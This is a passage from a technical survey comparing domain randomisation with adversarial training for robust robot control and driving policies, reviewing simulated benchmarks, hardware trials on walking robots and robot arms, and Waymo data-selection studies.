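| Hopper, main | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah, main | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Half-Cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, main | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

A single adversary made almost no difference on the main tests, although it helped on the held-out tests for Hopper and Ant. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto's adversary did better because its designers had chosen the points where it could push. Randomisation performed best on Hopper and Ant, but worst by a wide margin on Half-Cheetah.

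The two methods nearly tied overall on Hopper's held-out tests, but the randomised policy was much more consistent. It scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight combinations, while the policy trained against three adversaries scored above 2,000 in five and only about 600 in the other three. The randomised policy's worst score was therefore more than twice as high, even though it was trained for average performance.

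On Hopper, held-out scores rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then generally declined. Total training stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger population trained less, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish that this caused the decline. They also had no firm explanation for why populations help at all. A group of several adversaries may simply be more likely to include a strong one.

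The adversarial policies' results on Hopper and Half-Cheetah are impressive because the policies never trained on altered mass or friction. However, they benefited indirectly from the test, because Vinitsky and colleagues chose each method's learning settings by its score on the main test ranges.

### Losing on its own training range

In the Half-Cheetah task, randomised training drew friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9, the same range used in the main test. Yet the randomised policy averaged 3,864, while a policy trained without any variation averaged 5,659. The randomised policy did much better on the most slippery floors but far worse on the rest. When Vinitsky and colleagues drew friction from 0.5 to 1.5 instead, randomisation became the most robust method.

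The randomised policy's average score was also about 1,800 points lower than the ordinary policy's, although randomised training was trying to maximise that average. Its poor results therefore can't be explained only by the fact that an average lets a policy trade performance on some floors for performance on others. The training algorithm failed to find a better policy that was available to it, even though coverage was as complete as it could be. Vinitsky and colleagues put part of the blame on optimisation difficulties. Perhaps the slippery floors led the policy to adopt a gait early in training that it could not later change, but the experiment did not test this.

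The theoretical guarantee for domain randomisation assumes that training finds the policy with the best average performance, but here it clearly did not. The friction range alone does not explain the failure, because randomisation performed better on Ant with the same range of 0.1 to 0.9. An engineer may have to try a range on a particular robot to find out whether the policy can learn from it.

### Adversaries that choose the physics

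An adversary that adds to the motor commands can't reproduce every effect of a heavier torso or a slippery floor. Later methods let the adversary set the mass and friction directly, within the same limits as randomisation, which makes the comparison between the two approaches fairer. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) introduced one such method, M2TD3. It learns to estimate the policy's return for any set of physical parameters, and the adversary moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the estimate.

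*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports worst-case scores for five settings of Ant, Half-Cheetah and Hopper. Randomisation scores higher than RARL in all five and lower than M2TD3 in four. However, RARL used an older learning algorithm than randomisation did, which could explain part of the gap between them.

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) built every method on the same base algorithm, so that differences between algorithms would not affect the comparison. It varied three physical parameters for each simulated body. For Half-Cheetah, these were the floor's friction, from 0.1 to 4.0, and the masses of the torso and one thigh. After five million training steps, each policy was tested on an evenly spaced grid of values across the ranges. The table shows averages over five bodies, on a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

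| Method | Worst case on the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Randomisation had the best average performance and M2TD3 the best worst-case performance, which are the measures they train for. RARL also trains for the worst case, but its worst-case performance was better than randomisation's only on Ant and on a humanoid that has to stand up, and was worse on Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker. Its average performance was below that of ordinary training. The humanoid results varied too much between training runs to be informative, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that large variances make many of these comparisons uncertain.

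The choice between randomisation and M2TD3 depends on whether average or worst-case performance matters more. M2TD3 seems to outperform RARL on both.

### Pessimism without an opponent

Zhang and colleagues do without a second agent and also without varied simulators. Their policy trains in a single simulated world, and the algorithm makes its estimates more pessimistic. When it estimates how good an action is, it computes

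reward + γ × (expected value of the next state) − α × (sensitivity of that value to errors in the model)

where γ discounts future reward and α sets the size of the errors to guard against. For small errors, subtracting this penalty is roughly the same as assuming the worst error within a ball of radius α. An action whose outcome depends heavily on the exact friction therefore looks less attractive than one that works on any floor.

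In the adversarial version, the ball becomes an ellipse that allows larger errors in the parameters that matter most. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a particle moving towards a target that is further away horizontally than vertically. Horizontal friction affects the outcome more, so the ellipse extends 0.8 in that direction and 0.6 in the other.

On six simulated tasks, with four physical parameters altered one at a time, this version of the penalty had the best average rank on four, tied for best on one and came second on the other. These tests compared it with other penalties but not with randomisation. The comparison with randomisation trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The penalty was good enough to replace randomisation for standing up, but randomisation was better for walking. Randomisation had an advantage because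 its ranges, such as a mass of 10 to 14 kg and sensor delays of up to 40 milliseconds, matched those Zhang and colleagues list for the real robot. The penalised policy had trained only on a 12 kg robot with no delay.

Zhang and colleagues also report trouble randomising the gain of the motor controllers, which sets how strongly a motor corrects an error in its position. The policy failed to learn even in simulation when the range was wide, and when the range was narrow it learned but did not work on the robot. Half-Cheetah's friction range had caused a similar problem.

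### Why adversarial training gets stuck

Adversarial training has its own optimisation problems. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, studied an adversary that slightly falsifies the policy's observations without changing the physics. They did not compare adversarial training with randomisation, so their results are evidence about how hard worst-case training is, not about which method works better.

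Their theory allows the adversary to make only changes that leave the best action the same, so the best policy without an attack is also the best under attack. Training for robustness should therefore not reduce the return without an attack. In practice, training against the strongest adversary reduced that return by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on Half-Cheetah and 68% on Ant. But the worst return under six kinds of attack rose on all four tasks, including from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant.

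Li and colleagues explain the loss by comparing training to climbing a landscape in which height is the return. A strong adversary lowers the ground wherever the policy is fragile, which creates valleys between the robust regions. Training moves only uphill in small steps, so it can't cross these valleys and stops at the nearest robust peak, even if that peak is low. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended on a low peak.

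Their remedy was a gentler adversary that changes the policy's actions as much as possible instead of minimising its return. Training against this adversary rather than the strongest one raised the return without an attack by 75% to 156%, and also raised the worst return under attack. With some ordinary training mixed in, the Half-Cheetah policy scored 4,837 without an attack and 3,181 under the worst one, compared with 5,048 and −213 for the ordinary policy. Most of the apparent loss in return without an attack from robust training on this task therefore came from the search getting stuck.

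Randomisation failed on Half-Cheetah even though a better policy for its objective existed, and adversarial training can fail in the same way. Every comparison above is therefore between two algorithms as they were run, and the one that performed better may not have the better objective.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The lesson of the friction range has held up on newer algorithms. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 control tasks, with no randomisation and with four widths of randomisation. The narrowest multiplied masses by 0.85 to 1.15 and the widest by 0.5 to 1.8, with other parameters widened in step. In one test, all the parameters lay outside the narrowest ranges but inside the two widest, yet training on the two widest did not consistently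 beat the alternatives. On the finger-spin task, training on the narrowest ranges worked well even though they covered none of the test values. Hamed and colleagues conclude that wide ranges make the problem harder to learn and leave less training experience for each set of conditions. Their experiments did not include an adversary.

Adversaries also need careful limits. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable. Eight years later, *UACER* (2025) still sets the adversary's force separately for each task and caps it to keep the policy from collapsing. Vinitsky and colleagues see an advantage in adversaries not needing a carefully chosen range of physical parameters, but someone still has to choose the range of forces.

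Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, try to make the adversary restrain itself. Its objective is a ratio:

(total cost to the policy) ÷ (total squared size of the pushes)

The adversary gains from pushing harder only if the policy's cost grows proportionally faster than the square of the push. On a double pendulum, the policy trained against this adversary had the lowest cost of all the methods compared, including randomisation, the non-adversarial reference. It had the lowest cost at every level of force, including one beyond the adversary's training limit, and in eight of nine combinations of altered masses, although its training never varied mass. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. These results clearly favour adversarial training, but they come from two balancing tasks, and the force tests used the same kind of disturbance that the adversary applied in training.

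*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines the two approaches. Kim and Sreenath argue that uniform sampling gives every variation equal weight, while adversaries can miss a worst case that lies between the ones they sample. Their method starts with simulated worlds with varied physics and, like Active Domain Randomisation, shifts training towards the harmful ones. It then adds a second layer of pessimism within each run. They report better results than other robust methods, both inside and outside the training conditions.

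Overall, the older results still hold. A single adversary of the kind used in 2017 is usually a worse choice than randomisation, but better-controlled adversaries can do better than randomisation, most clearly when worst-case performance matters most.

### A test range known in advance

The standard test has changed little since 2017. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still measures robustness by testing policies across preset ranges of mass and friction. It adds a useful check by training a new adversary against the finished policy, so that a policy can't score well merely because it has adapted to the adversary it trained against.

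Unlike much of the driving research, these experiments compare adversaries with real coverage sampling. Every friction value appears equally often in randomised training and counts equally in the test. But coverage is unusually easy to achieve here. Ten values for each of three parameters make 1,000 different worlds, and a single graphics card can simulate four times as many at once. By contrast, a road scene with five other cars takes 20 numbers to describe if each car has a lane, position, speed and braking time. Ten values for each number would give 10²⁰ scenes, even without pedestrians or ice, and random draws would reach almost none of them.

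In several of these comparisons, the policies trained with randomisation also saw the exact range of conditions used in the test, and no designer has an equivalent list of conditions for traffic. Randomisation's wins over adversaries on Hopper and Ant are therefore weak evidence that it would win in driving. The results don't support adversaries for driving either, because a larger space also makes an adversary's search harder. The optimisation failures are more likely to carry over, since a driving policy has to learn from a much wider range of situations than the Half-Cheetah policy did.

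## Tests on physical robots

Hardware tests show better than simulation how well a training method prepares a policy for the unexpected, because a physical robot meets conditions that nobody specified in advance. These tests are slow, though, and most of the studies below ran only 10 to 40 trials per condition. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in the long run could by chance score 83% in one set of 40 trials and 98% in the next, so small differences in success rate are weak evidence that one method is better.

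### Adversarial objects for a grasping robot

Ren and Majumdar's method, DRAGEN, trains a robot arm on objects that are hard for its current policy to pick up. Distorting an object's surface directly would mostly produce unrealistic shapes, so they first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a 3D shape into 128 numbers and the other rebuilds the shape from them. Small changes to these numbers usually produce another plausible object, such as a mug with a narrower opening.

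Another network uses the 128 numbers to predict how badly the current policy grasps an object, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator finds the true score by repeating the grasp at up to ten friction values, rising from 0.10 to 0.55, until the robot holds on. An object scores 0 if the robot can lift it at the lowest friction and 1 if the robot drops it even at the highest. Ren and Majumdar had first scored each grasp as a success or failure, but with that scoring the search produced little useful variety.

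The algorithm creates an adversarial object by running the inner search of Sinha and colleagues on an object's 128 compressed numbers instead of the raw data. It starts from an existing object and changes the numbers in small steps that raise the predicted cost, with a penalty for moving away from the original, until the predicted cost has risen by a set fraction of its range. Ren and Majumdar also limit how sharply the predicted cost can change between neighbouring objects, so that distance reflects differences that matter for grasping. Each of the 30 rounds adds 128 new objects to the training set, and the policy then trains on old and new objects together.

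Whether the method helps can depend on when the adversary's search stops. Ren and Majumdar varied the stopping point in a simulated task where a motor swings a pendulum upright using a camera that faces a handwritten digit, which the adversary alters. When the search raised the predicted cost by 20% of its range, the policy scored 0.84 on unfamiliar handwriting. At 40%, it scored 0.65, below the 0.73 it reached with no generated digits.

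Ren and Majumdar had a Franka Panda arm try to pick up 40 everyday objects. They tested three policies per training method, each trained with a different random seed. For domain randomisation, they combined basic shapes at random into new objects. EGAD is a ready-made set of objects that range from easy to very hard to grasp.

| Objects added in training | Score on the original training objects, in simulation | Success on the real robot, by policy |
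|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 85%, 85%, 82.5% |
| Random shapes | 0.87 | 90%, 90%, 90% |
| EGAD | 0.88 | 92.5%, 90%, 90% |
| DRAGEN | 0.91 | 97.5%, 97.5%, 95% |

With one grasp per object, the DRAGEN policies failed on 4 of 120 grasps and the randomised policies on 12. Every DRAGEN policy beat every randomised one. But all the policies were tested on the same 40 objects, so these results are weaker evidence than 120 independent trials would be. Every policy failed to pick up the same object, a wooden cube almost as wide as the gripper.

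The test shows that training on adversarial objects can work better on a real robot than training on random ones. It doesn't show that adversarial selection caused the improvement, because DRAGEN's objects were more realistic as well as harder. The random shapes were irregular and didn't resemble household objects. A fairer test of broad coverage would draw random variants from the same autoencoder.

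Ren and Majumdar ran something close to that comparison on the pendulum. Random changes to the compressed numbers, roughly the same size as the adversary's, gave lower scores for all seven digits they tried, though the gap was 0.015 or less for two of them. However, the random version also differed in using an autoencoder trained without the cost predictor, and its images were worse. They did not repeat the comparison on the arm, so the doubt that one of them raised a year later remains open.

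### Learned attacks on a walking robot

Randomisation has worked well on real legged robots, including the one that Zhang and colleagues trained to walk. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weaknesses that remain in policies trained this way. They attacked two walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple policy that walked without sensing the terrain. The other had helped a team win the US defence research agency DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in caves and tunnels.

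Shi and colleagues use an attacker that is itself a reinforcement learning policy. It loses reward for every moment the robot stays up and gains reward for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors. They also tried the usual adversary, which receives the negative of the walking policy's reward. That adversary made the robot follow its speed commands badly but did not knock it over.

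In simulation, the attacker could push the simple policy's robot with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about the force needed to hold up a 10 kg weight. Four standard tests with random pushes of the same size caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the learned attacker toppled the robot every time. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes with a joystick, and only three made the robot fall.

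The simple policy had not trained on random pushes, so Shi and colleagues trained a similar one with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. The new policy survived larger pushes than one trained without them, but a learned attacker with the same 100-newton limit could still make it fall. After they fine-tuned the policy on the attacks, it took even larger forces to bring the robot down. They conclude that domain randomisation is not enough by itself and that adversarial attacks can complement it.

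The random forces and the attacks had the same limit, so too narrow a range of random forces cannot explain the falls. Random draws covered the full range of individual pushes but hardly any of the possible sequences. Even with only eight possible directions per push, ten pushes over two seconds could form about a billion sequences. An attacker that reacts to the robot's movements can time each push for when the robot is least stable.

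For the contest policy, Shi and colleagues chose limits based on experience in the field:

- The attacker could set speed commands of up to 0.5 metres per second in any direction.
- It could falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees. On flat indoor ground, the real estimate was already wrong by almost that much at its worst.
- In simulation, it could also pull on the feet with up to 15 newtons.

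Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, which ruled out attacks that jump between extremes. None of the three kinds of disturbance could topple the robot alone, but any two together could.

Nobody can apply the foot forces precisely to a real robot, so the hardware test used only the commands and the orientation errors. The real ANYmal lost its balance when the errors could reach 3 degrees and stayed up when they were limited to 2, as it had in simulation. This match shows that the attacker had found a weakness in the policy and not just a flaw in the simulator.

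Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the contest policy in simulation, where the robot faced the learned attacker with a probability of 5% and random disturbances otherwise. They kept this probability low because the attacks topple the robot so easily that frequent attacks can make it over-cautious. New attackers trained against the fine-tuned policy could not topple the robot in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. With the fine-tuned policy, the real robot also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it quickly lost its balance with the original policy. Shi and colleagues report these hardware results only as successes or failures, without the number of trials.

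Ordinary walking barely changed on flat ground, rough ground, stairs and loose stones. The average error in following speed commands changed by −0.006 to +0.008 metres per second. Average joint torque, a measure of effort, rose by at most 0.42 newton metres, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76.

The fine-tuned policy was compared with the same policy before fine-tuning, so nobody knows whether more training on random disturbances would have helped as much on the whiteboard. More of that training probably would not have stopped the learned attacks, given the 100-newton policy's results. About 95% of the fine-tuning still used random disturbances, so the result supports adding a few hard cases to broad coverage but is little evidence on whether they could replace it.

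In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately left sideways pushes out of a policy's random training. An attacker soon learned to topple the robot by pushing it to the left. Fine-tuning on that attack fixed the weakness but left the robot vulnerable to pushes to the right, which took a second attacker and another round of fine-tuning to fix. An engineer who had noticed the gap could have fixed both sides at once by widening the randomisation. Attackers are most valuable for finding gaps that nobody has noticed, but each one tends to settle on a single weakness.

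### When the adversary alters the sensor readings

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. Their wheeled robot follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network detects gestures in the camera images that tell the robot to start or stop following. Another uses readings from a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, to select one of seven movements, such as forward or backward left.

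For the camera network, the adversary changed each pixel's colour values by up to one or two steps out of 256, too little for people to see. For the lidar network, Lechner and colleagues used a generalised form of adversarial training. They defined sets of readings in which something was closer than 20 centimetres, and trained the network until they could guarantee that it would never output a forward movement for any of those readings. They did this at three levels of strictness. At the lowest, three neighbouring beams had to detect the obstacle, while at the higher levels one beam was enough.

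They then ran each network through seven scenarios on the real robot, such as driving around boxes or out of a garage.

| Network | Standard training | Mildest adversary | Middle | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off | 2 | 2 | – | 18 |
| Lidar: scenarios completed | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

With suitably altered lidar readings, the standard network would drive the robot forward even with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The safer networks did not have this dangerous flaw, but they failed in ordinary use.

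Lechner and colleagues also describe how the failures are distributed, using three definitions:

- A transient error is a mistake on one input when the network is right on every other input close to it. A robot that misreads a gesture for a single video frame makes this kind of error.
- A systematic error affects all the data. A steering network that always pulls to the left would be an example.
- A conditional error affects one region of the inputs. The network's average error is above a chosen threshold inside the region and below it everywhere else.

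The camera network's mistakes were spread across the scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues class them as transient. The lidar networks made conditional errors. At the two milder levels, they failed only while driving forward, close to the border of the forbidden readings. All three failed in a narrow hallway, where a robot must drive forward close to the walls. Lechner and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the average error after such training is at least as high outside the protected sets as inside them.

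A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested whether larger networks and newer training methods would change the earlier result. It evaluated 456 models on gesture recognition, lidar following and simulated driving, but included no new trials on a robot. Standard training still gave the best results overall. In the driving task, most models with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Adversarial training made driving much worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data, so resistance to pixel noise did not carry over to natural changes in the camera images.

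The largest gesture network was an exception. With the best adversarial method, its accuracy under attack rose from 21% to 90%, and its accuracy on new, unaltered images rose from 86% to 89%. But a much smaller network with standard training reached 94% on the unaltered images. The earlier robot trials had suggested that acceptable behaviour needs accuracy above 90%.

These studies are good evidence against adversaries that alter observations, but the 2022 question is about adversaries that change the situation. Training on pixel noise teaches the network to give the same output for images that a camera would almost never produce, and it adds no new people, gestures or lighting. An oddly shaped mug changes what the robot has to do, so the policy can learn a new way to grasp. The lidar sets are also artificial, because they include any combination of distances up to three or four metres for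 the remaining beams, even though walls and furniture give neighbouring beams similar distances.

Whether an attack changes sensor readings or situations does not fully explain the results, because Shi and colleagues' attacker also falsified a sensor reading, and training on it helped. The errors it introduced were close in size and speed to those the robot's own sensors produce, which may be the more important difference. Shi and colleagues also used attacks in about 5% of training, whereas the usual adversarial training of a camera network alters every image. Their walking policy could also discover new movements by trial and error, while Lechner and colleagues' networks learned from labelled examples.

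### Retraining manipulation policies on their failures

Newer studies of robot arms find a policy's failures, retrain on them and check whether ordinary performance suffers. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to an object's shape that make a trained policy fail. An engineer or a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks a few points on the object's surface. The search moves those points and bends the surrounding surface smoothly to fit. In each of ten rounds, it tests ten variants in a simulator and keeps those on which the policy does worst.

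One of Goel and colleagues' tasks was to push a USB plug into a socket. They 3D-printed two of the deformed plugs and ran 40 trials per shape on a real arm. They then retrained a copy of the policy on each deformed plug together with the original, and tested the copies without further training on the robot.

| Policy | Original plug | Deformed plug 1 | Deformed plug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90% | 22.5% | 55% |
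| Retrained on plug 1 | 85% | 90% | – |
| Retrained on plug 2 | 95% | – | 82.5% |

Retraining repaired most of the damage, but one of the two retrained policies probably got worse on the original plug, although Goel and colleagues say that performance on it was preserved. On the real robot, that policy's success rate fell from 90% to 85%, a difference of two trials out of 40 that could easily be chance. Its drop in simulation, from 96% to 87.5%, is stronger evidence because each rate came from 128 trials. The other policy, retrained on plug 2, lost nothing in simulation. Neither policy receives any direct information about the plug's shape, so each has to find movements that work for both plugs, and that may be harder for some pairs than for others.

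Goel and colleagues tested each policy only on the deformed plug it had trained on, so the hardware test does not show whether retraining helps with other unusual plugs. They also did not retrain a policy on randomly deformed plugs, which would have been a strong baseline because random changes are fairly good at finding difficult shapes. On 22 household objects, the worst shapes from random changes cut a grasping policy's success by an average of 65%, compared with 76% for the worst shapes from the guided search.

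Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, looked for difficult conditions instead of difficult shapes. Majumdar also co-wrote DRAGEN. Their policies had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. One policy's success rate fell to about 10% when the table height changed by a few centimetres, but stayed about the same when a person stood close by. Engineers would have struggled to guess this, and testing every condition on the robot takes a long time.

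The study's method predicts the failures from edited photographs. An image generator changes ordinary camera pictures to show, for example, blue lighting or a rubbish bin on the table. A program then measures how far the policy's internal representation of each edited picture is from its representations of the training pictures. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited pictures whose representations are unusually far away. Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials across 12 conditions. On average, the predicted success rate was wrong by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

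The researchers then recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst, which were blue light, a changed table height and a blue tabletop. During retraining, a fifth of each batch came from these new recordings. Success rates rose two- to sevenfold in those three conditions. They also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of light and tabletop, for which there were no new recordings, and improved in ordinary conditions.

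This is the most encouraging hardware result for targeting a policy's weaknesses, because the benefit extended well beyond the targeted conditions. But the study again compared the retrained policy with the policy before retraining. Three hundred demonstrations spread evenly over all 12 conditions might have done as well or better. The method also depends on a kind of coverage, since engineers first have to list the conditions.

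*Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduces an adversary while demonstrations are being recorded, before a policy has been trained. One person operates the robot remotely to demonstrate a task while another interferes, for example by moving an orange as the robot reaches for it, or by changing the instruction after the robot has picked it up. The recordings then contain recoveries that ordinary demonstrations lack. The second person makes the task harder for the demonstrator without knowing which situations will be hard for the trained policy, so this is not adversarial training in the usual sense.

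Huang and colleagues used the recordings to fine-tune π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The disturbed set had 96,000 video frames and the ordinary set 90,000. Recording and labelling took about 73 minutes for the disturbed set and 70 for the ordinary one, though the disturbed set needed two people. Each test had ten trials on a real robot.

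Training on disturbed demonstrations did not worsen performance on the ordinary task. When the fruit was near the middle of a table of standard height, both policies picked it up every time. The policy trained on disturbed demonstrations placed it correctly in all ten trials, compared with eight for the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. When the fruit was elsewhere on the table, the policy trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded in every trial, while the other always failed. A policy trained on only about a fifth of the disturbed data averaged 65% success across still and changing scenes, compared with 24% for the policy trained on all the ordinary data.

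Much of this advantage may come from coverage. In the ordinary demonstrations, the fruit lay near the middle of the table and the table's height never changed, whereas the disturbed demonstrations varied both. A policy trained without any oranges near the edge of the table may well fail there, whether or not anyone moved the orange during training. To find out how much the interference contributed, Huang and colleagues would need a third set of demonstrations that varied the fruit's position and the table's height without anyone interfering.

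## Choosing hard or rare examples from recorded driving data

A company with a fleet of test cars records far more driving than it can usefully train on, so its engineers can compare training on hard cases with training on rare ones without generating new data. They can select the segments that policies handle worst, or those least like the rest of the recordings. Both kinds of segment show what a competent driver did, so the policy can learn from them by imitation.

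Two Waymo studies from 2022 seem to disagree about whether to choose hard examples. Bronstein and colleagues found that a planner, the software that decides where the car goes, crashed less often after training on hard segments. Jiang and colleagues found that an object detector improved less from training on objects it had gotten wrong than from training on randomly chosen ones.

### A planner trained on hard segments

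Bronstein and colleagues had more than five million segments, too many to find failures by running their policy on every one. They used existing simulations by Waymo's engineers, who regularly test new planning software by letting it drive through recorded segments. From these tests, the researchers took about 5,600 segments in which the software caused a crash or near miss, and 80,000 in which it did not.

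They then trained a difficulty model in two steps. First, they trained a network to match two overhead images of the same segment, one showing the recording car's path and the other showing the road and everyone else on it. This network turns each segment into a list of numbers, which a second, smaller network uses to predict whether planning software would fail. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1 but is not a true probability, because failures were far more common in the training examples than in ordinary driving. Those examples came from several planners in different regions, so the score reflects how hard a segment is for planners in general, whereas an adversary searches for the weak spots of one policy.

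The researchers sorted the driving log into ten equal groups by difficulty and tried three sampling schemes, each using a tenth of the data:

- **Hardest tenth:** the agent trains only on the top group.
- **Even spread over scores:** each group gets a weight equal to the range of scores it spans. The top group runs from 0.41 to 0.94, so it supplies about 57% of the training.
- **Gradual shift:** all groups start with equal weight. By the end, the hardest tenth supplies about 35% of the training and the easiest about 1%.

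Training aimed to make the agent both copy recorded actions and drive in a way that a second network could not distinguish from the recordings. The table gives results on the ordinary test set, averaged over ten training runs, with standard errors. Failures include collisions, leaving the road and leaving the planned route. Progress compares the distance the agent covered with the distance the recorded car covered.

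| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% ± 0.09 | 3.33% ± 0.20 | 81.2% ± 0.4 |
| Random tenth | 1.50% ± 0.09 | 3.28% ± 0.13 | 81.1% ± 0.4 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% ± 0.11 | 5.91% ± 0.13 | 81.9% ± 0.4 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% ± 0.09 | 3.10% ± 0.10 | 78.0% ± 1.3 |
| Even spread over scores | 1.17% ± 0.08 | 3.07% ± 0.17 | 80.7% ± 0.7 |
| Gradual shift to hard | 1.25% ± 0.04 | 2.92% ± 0.11 | 80.5% ± 0.4 |

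All three schemes probably reduced collisions, since each beat training on a random tenth of the log by two to three standard errors of the difference. Their collision rates are too close to rank the schemes against each other. The evidence on total failures is weaker, since the gradual shift beat the random tenth by about two standard errors and the other two by only about one. Training on the whole log was no better than training on a random tenth of it.

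The hardest-only and even-spread agents crashed much less than the others on the hardest segments. On easy segments they did no better than the random-tenth agent and sometimes worse, especially at staying on the road and on the route. The hardest-only agent also covered about three percentage points less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding the easiest tenth to its training data lowered total failures to 2.94%, but also doubled the amount of data. An agent trained on the hardest 1% failed in 3.66% of segments, more than with no selection, but it had a tenth as much data as the others.

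These tests used log replay. Bronstein and colleagues also ran two of the agents on segments where a learned program controlled at least eight of the other cars. The even-spread agent failed in 2.13% of these segments and the random-tenth agent in 3.05%. But the even-spread agent covered only 75.5% of the recorded distance, compared with 84.6% for the random-tenth agent.

Another set of experiments came closer to what an adversary does by choosing segments based on the agent's own errors. Every 1,000 training steps, the program measured the agent's average loss in each of the ten groups and sampled each group in proportion to exp(γ × loss). This is the theoretical formula linking the average to the worst case, with γ in place of 1/τ. At γ = 1, the hardest tenth soon made up at least 75% of the training samples. Collisions fell to 1.06%, the lowest rate in the study, and total failures fell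 to 2.88%.

This agent trained without the correction that makes oversampled segments count for less. With the correction, collisions rose to 1.99% and total failures to 3.93%, both worse than with a random tenth. One possible reason is that the corrected training minimises average imitation error, and copying a human more closely on an empty road does nothing to prevent crashes. Extra weight on hard segments may partly compensate for this. The correction also gives each of the few easy segments a large weight, which makes training noisier.

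The study does not show whether the benefit came from finding hard segments or from dropping empty ones. Nobody else was moving in about half the log. Bronstein and colleagues mention that a simple rule could remove such segments, but they did not test one. Their agent was also far from ready for the road, with collisions in 1.46% of ten-second segments, or about one every 11 minutes. An agent that crashes this often can learn a lot from the hardest tenth of ordinary driving, but one that seldom crashes would need much rarer examples.

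### A detector trained on rare objects

Jiang and colleagues trained a detector to find vehicles in lidar data, using human labels for a tenth of the training recordings in Waymo's public dataset and hiding the labels for the others. Each selection method then chose 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of the objects in the remaining recordings, for human labelling. In the main comparison, the detector labelled the rest.

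Their density-based method measures how unusual an object looks to the detector. It takes the detector's internal description of the object, reduces it to ten numbers, x, and feeds them to a normalising flow. This type of network learns a reversible mapping between the data and a simple bell-shaped distribution, which makes it possible to calculate a density for any object:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

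Here z is the point that the mapping assigns to x, and the last term accounts for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rareness score is −log p(x). An ordinary car has many close neighbours and gets a low score, while a flatbed trailer gets a high one. The score does not depend on whether the detector made a mistake. Some of the highest scores went to objects that people had labelled wrongly.

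Another method trains five detectors from different random starting points and measures how much their confidence in each object varies. Confidence varies more for unfamiliar objects, but also for objects that are hard to see. A filter therefore discards any object that has 200 or fewer laser points or is at least 50 metres away. The filter raised the share of selected vehicles that were over seven metres long from 13.7% to 24.6%. The share was 2.6% with random selection and 30.6% with density-based selection.

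The researchers also tried selection by error, using the true labels to rank vehicles by how badly the original detector had located them or how little confidence it had in them. Developers could not do this in practice, because the labels would not exist yet. The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the detector finds more of the real vehicles and makes fewer false detections. With no extra labels, the detector scored 0.845.

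| How the method chose vehicles for labelling | Average precision |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.873 |
| Largest predicted size | 0.865 |
| Largest errors, according to the true labels | 0.865 |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 0.869 |
| Disagreement, with hard objects filtered out | 0.886 |
| Low density | 0.882 |

Selecting by error was therefore no better than selecting at random, even with perfect knowledge of the errors. Jiang and colleagues report one score per method without a margin of error, so gaps of about 0.01 are weak evidence. The differences are much clearer on vehicles over seven metres long, where density-based selection scored 0.483, random selection 0.355 and selection by error 0.341.

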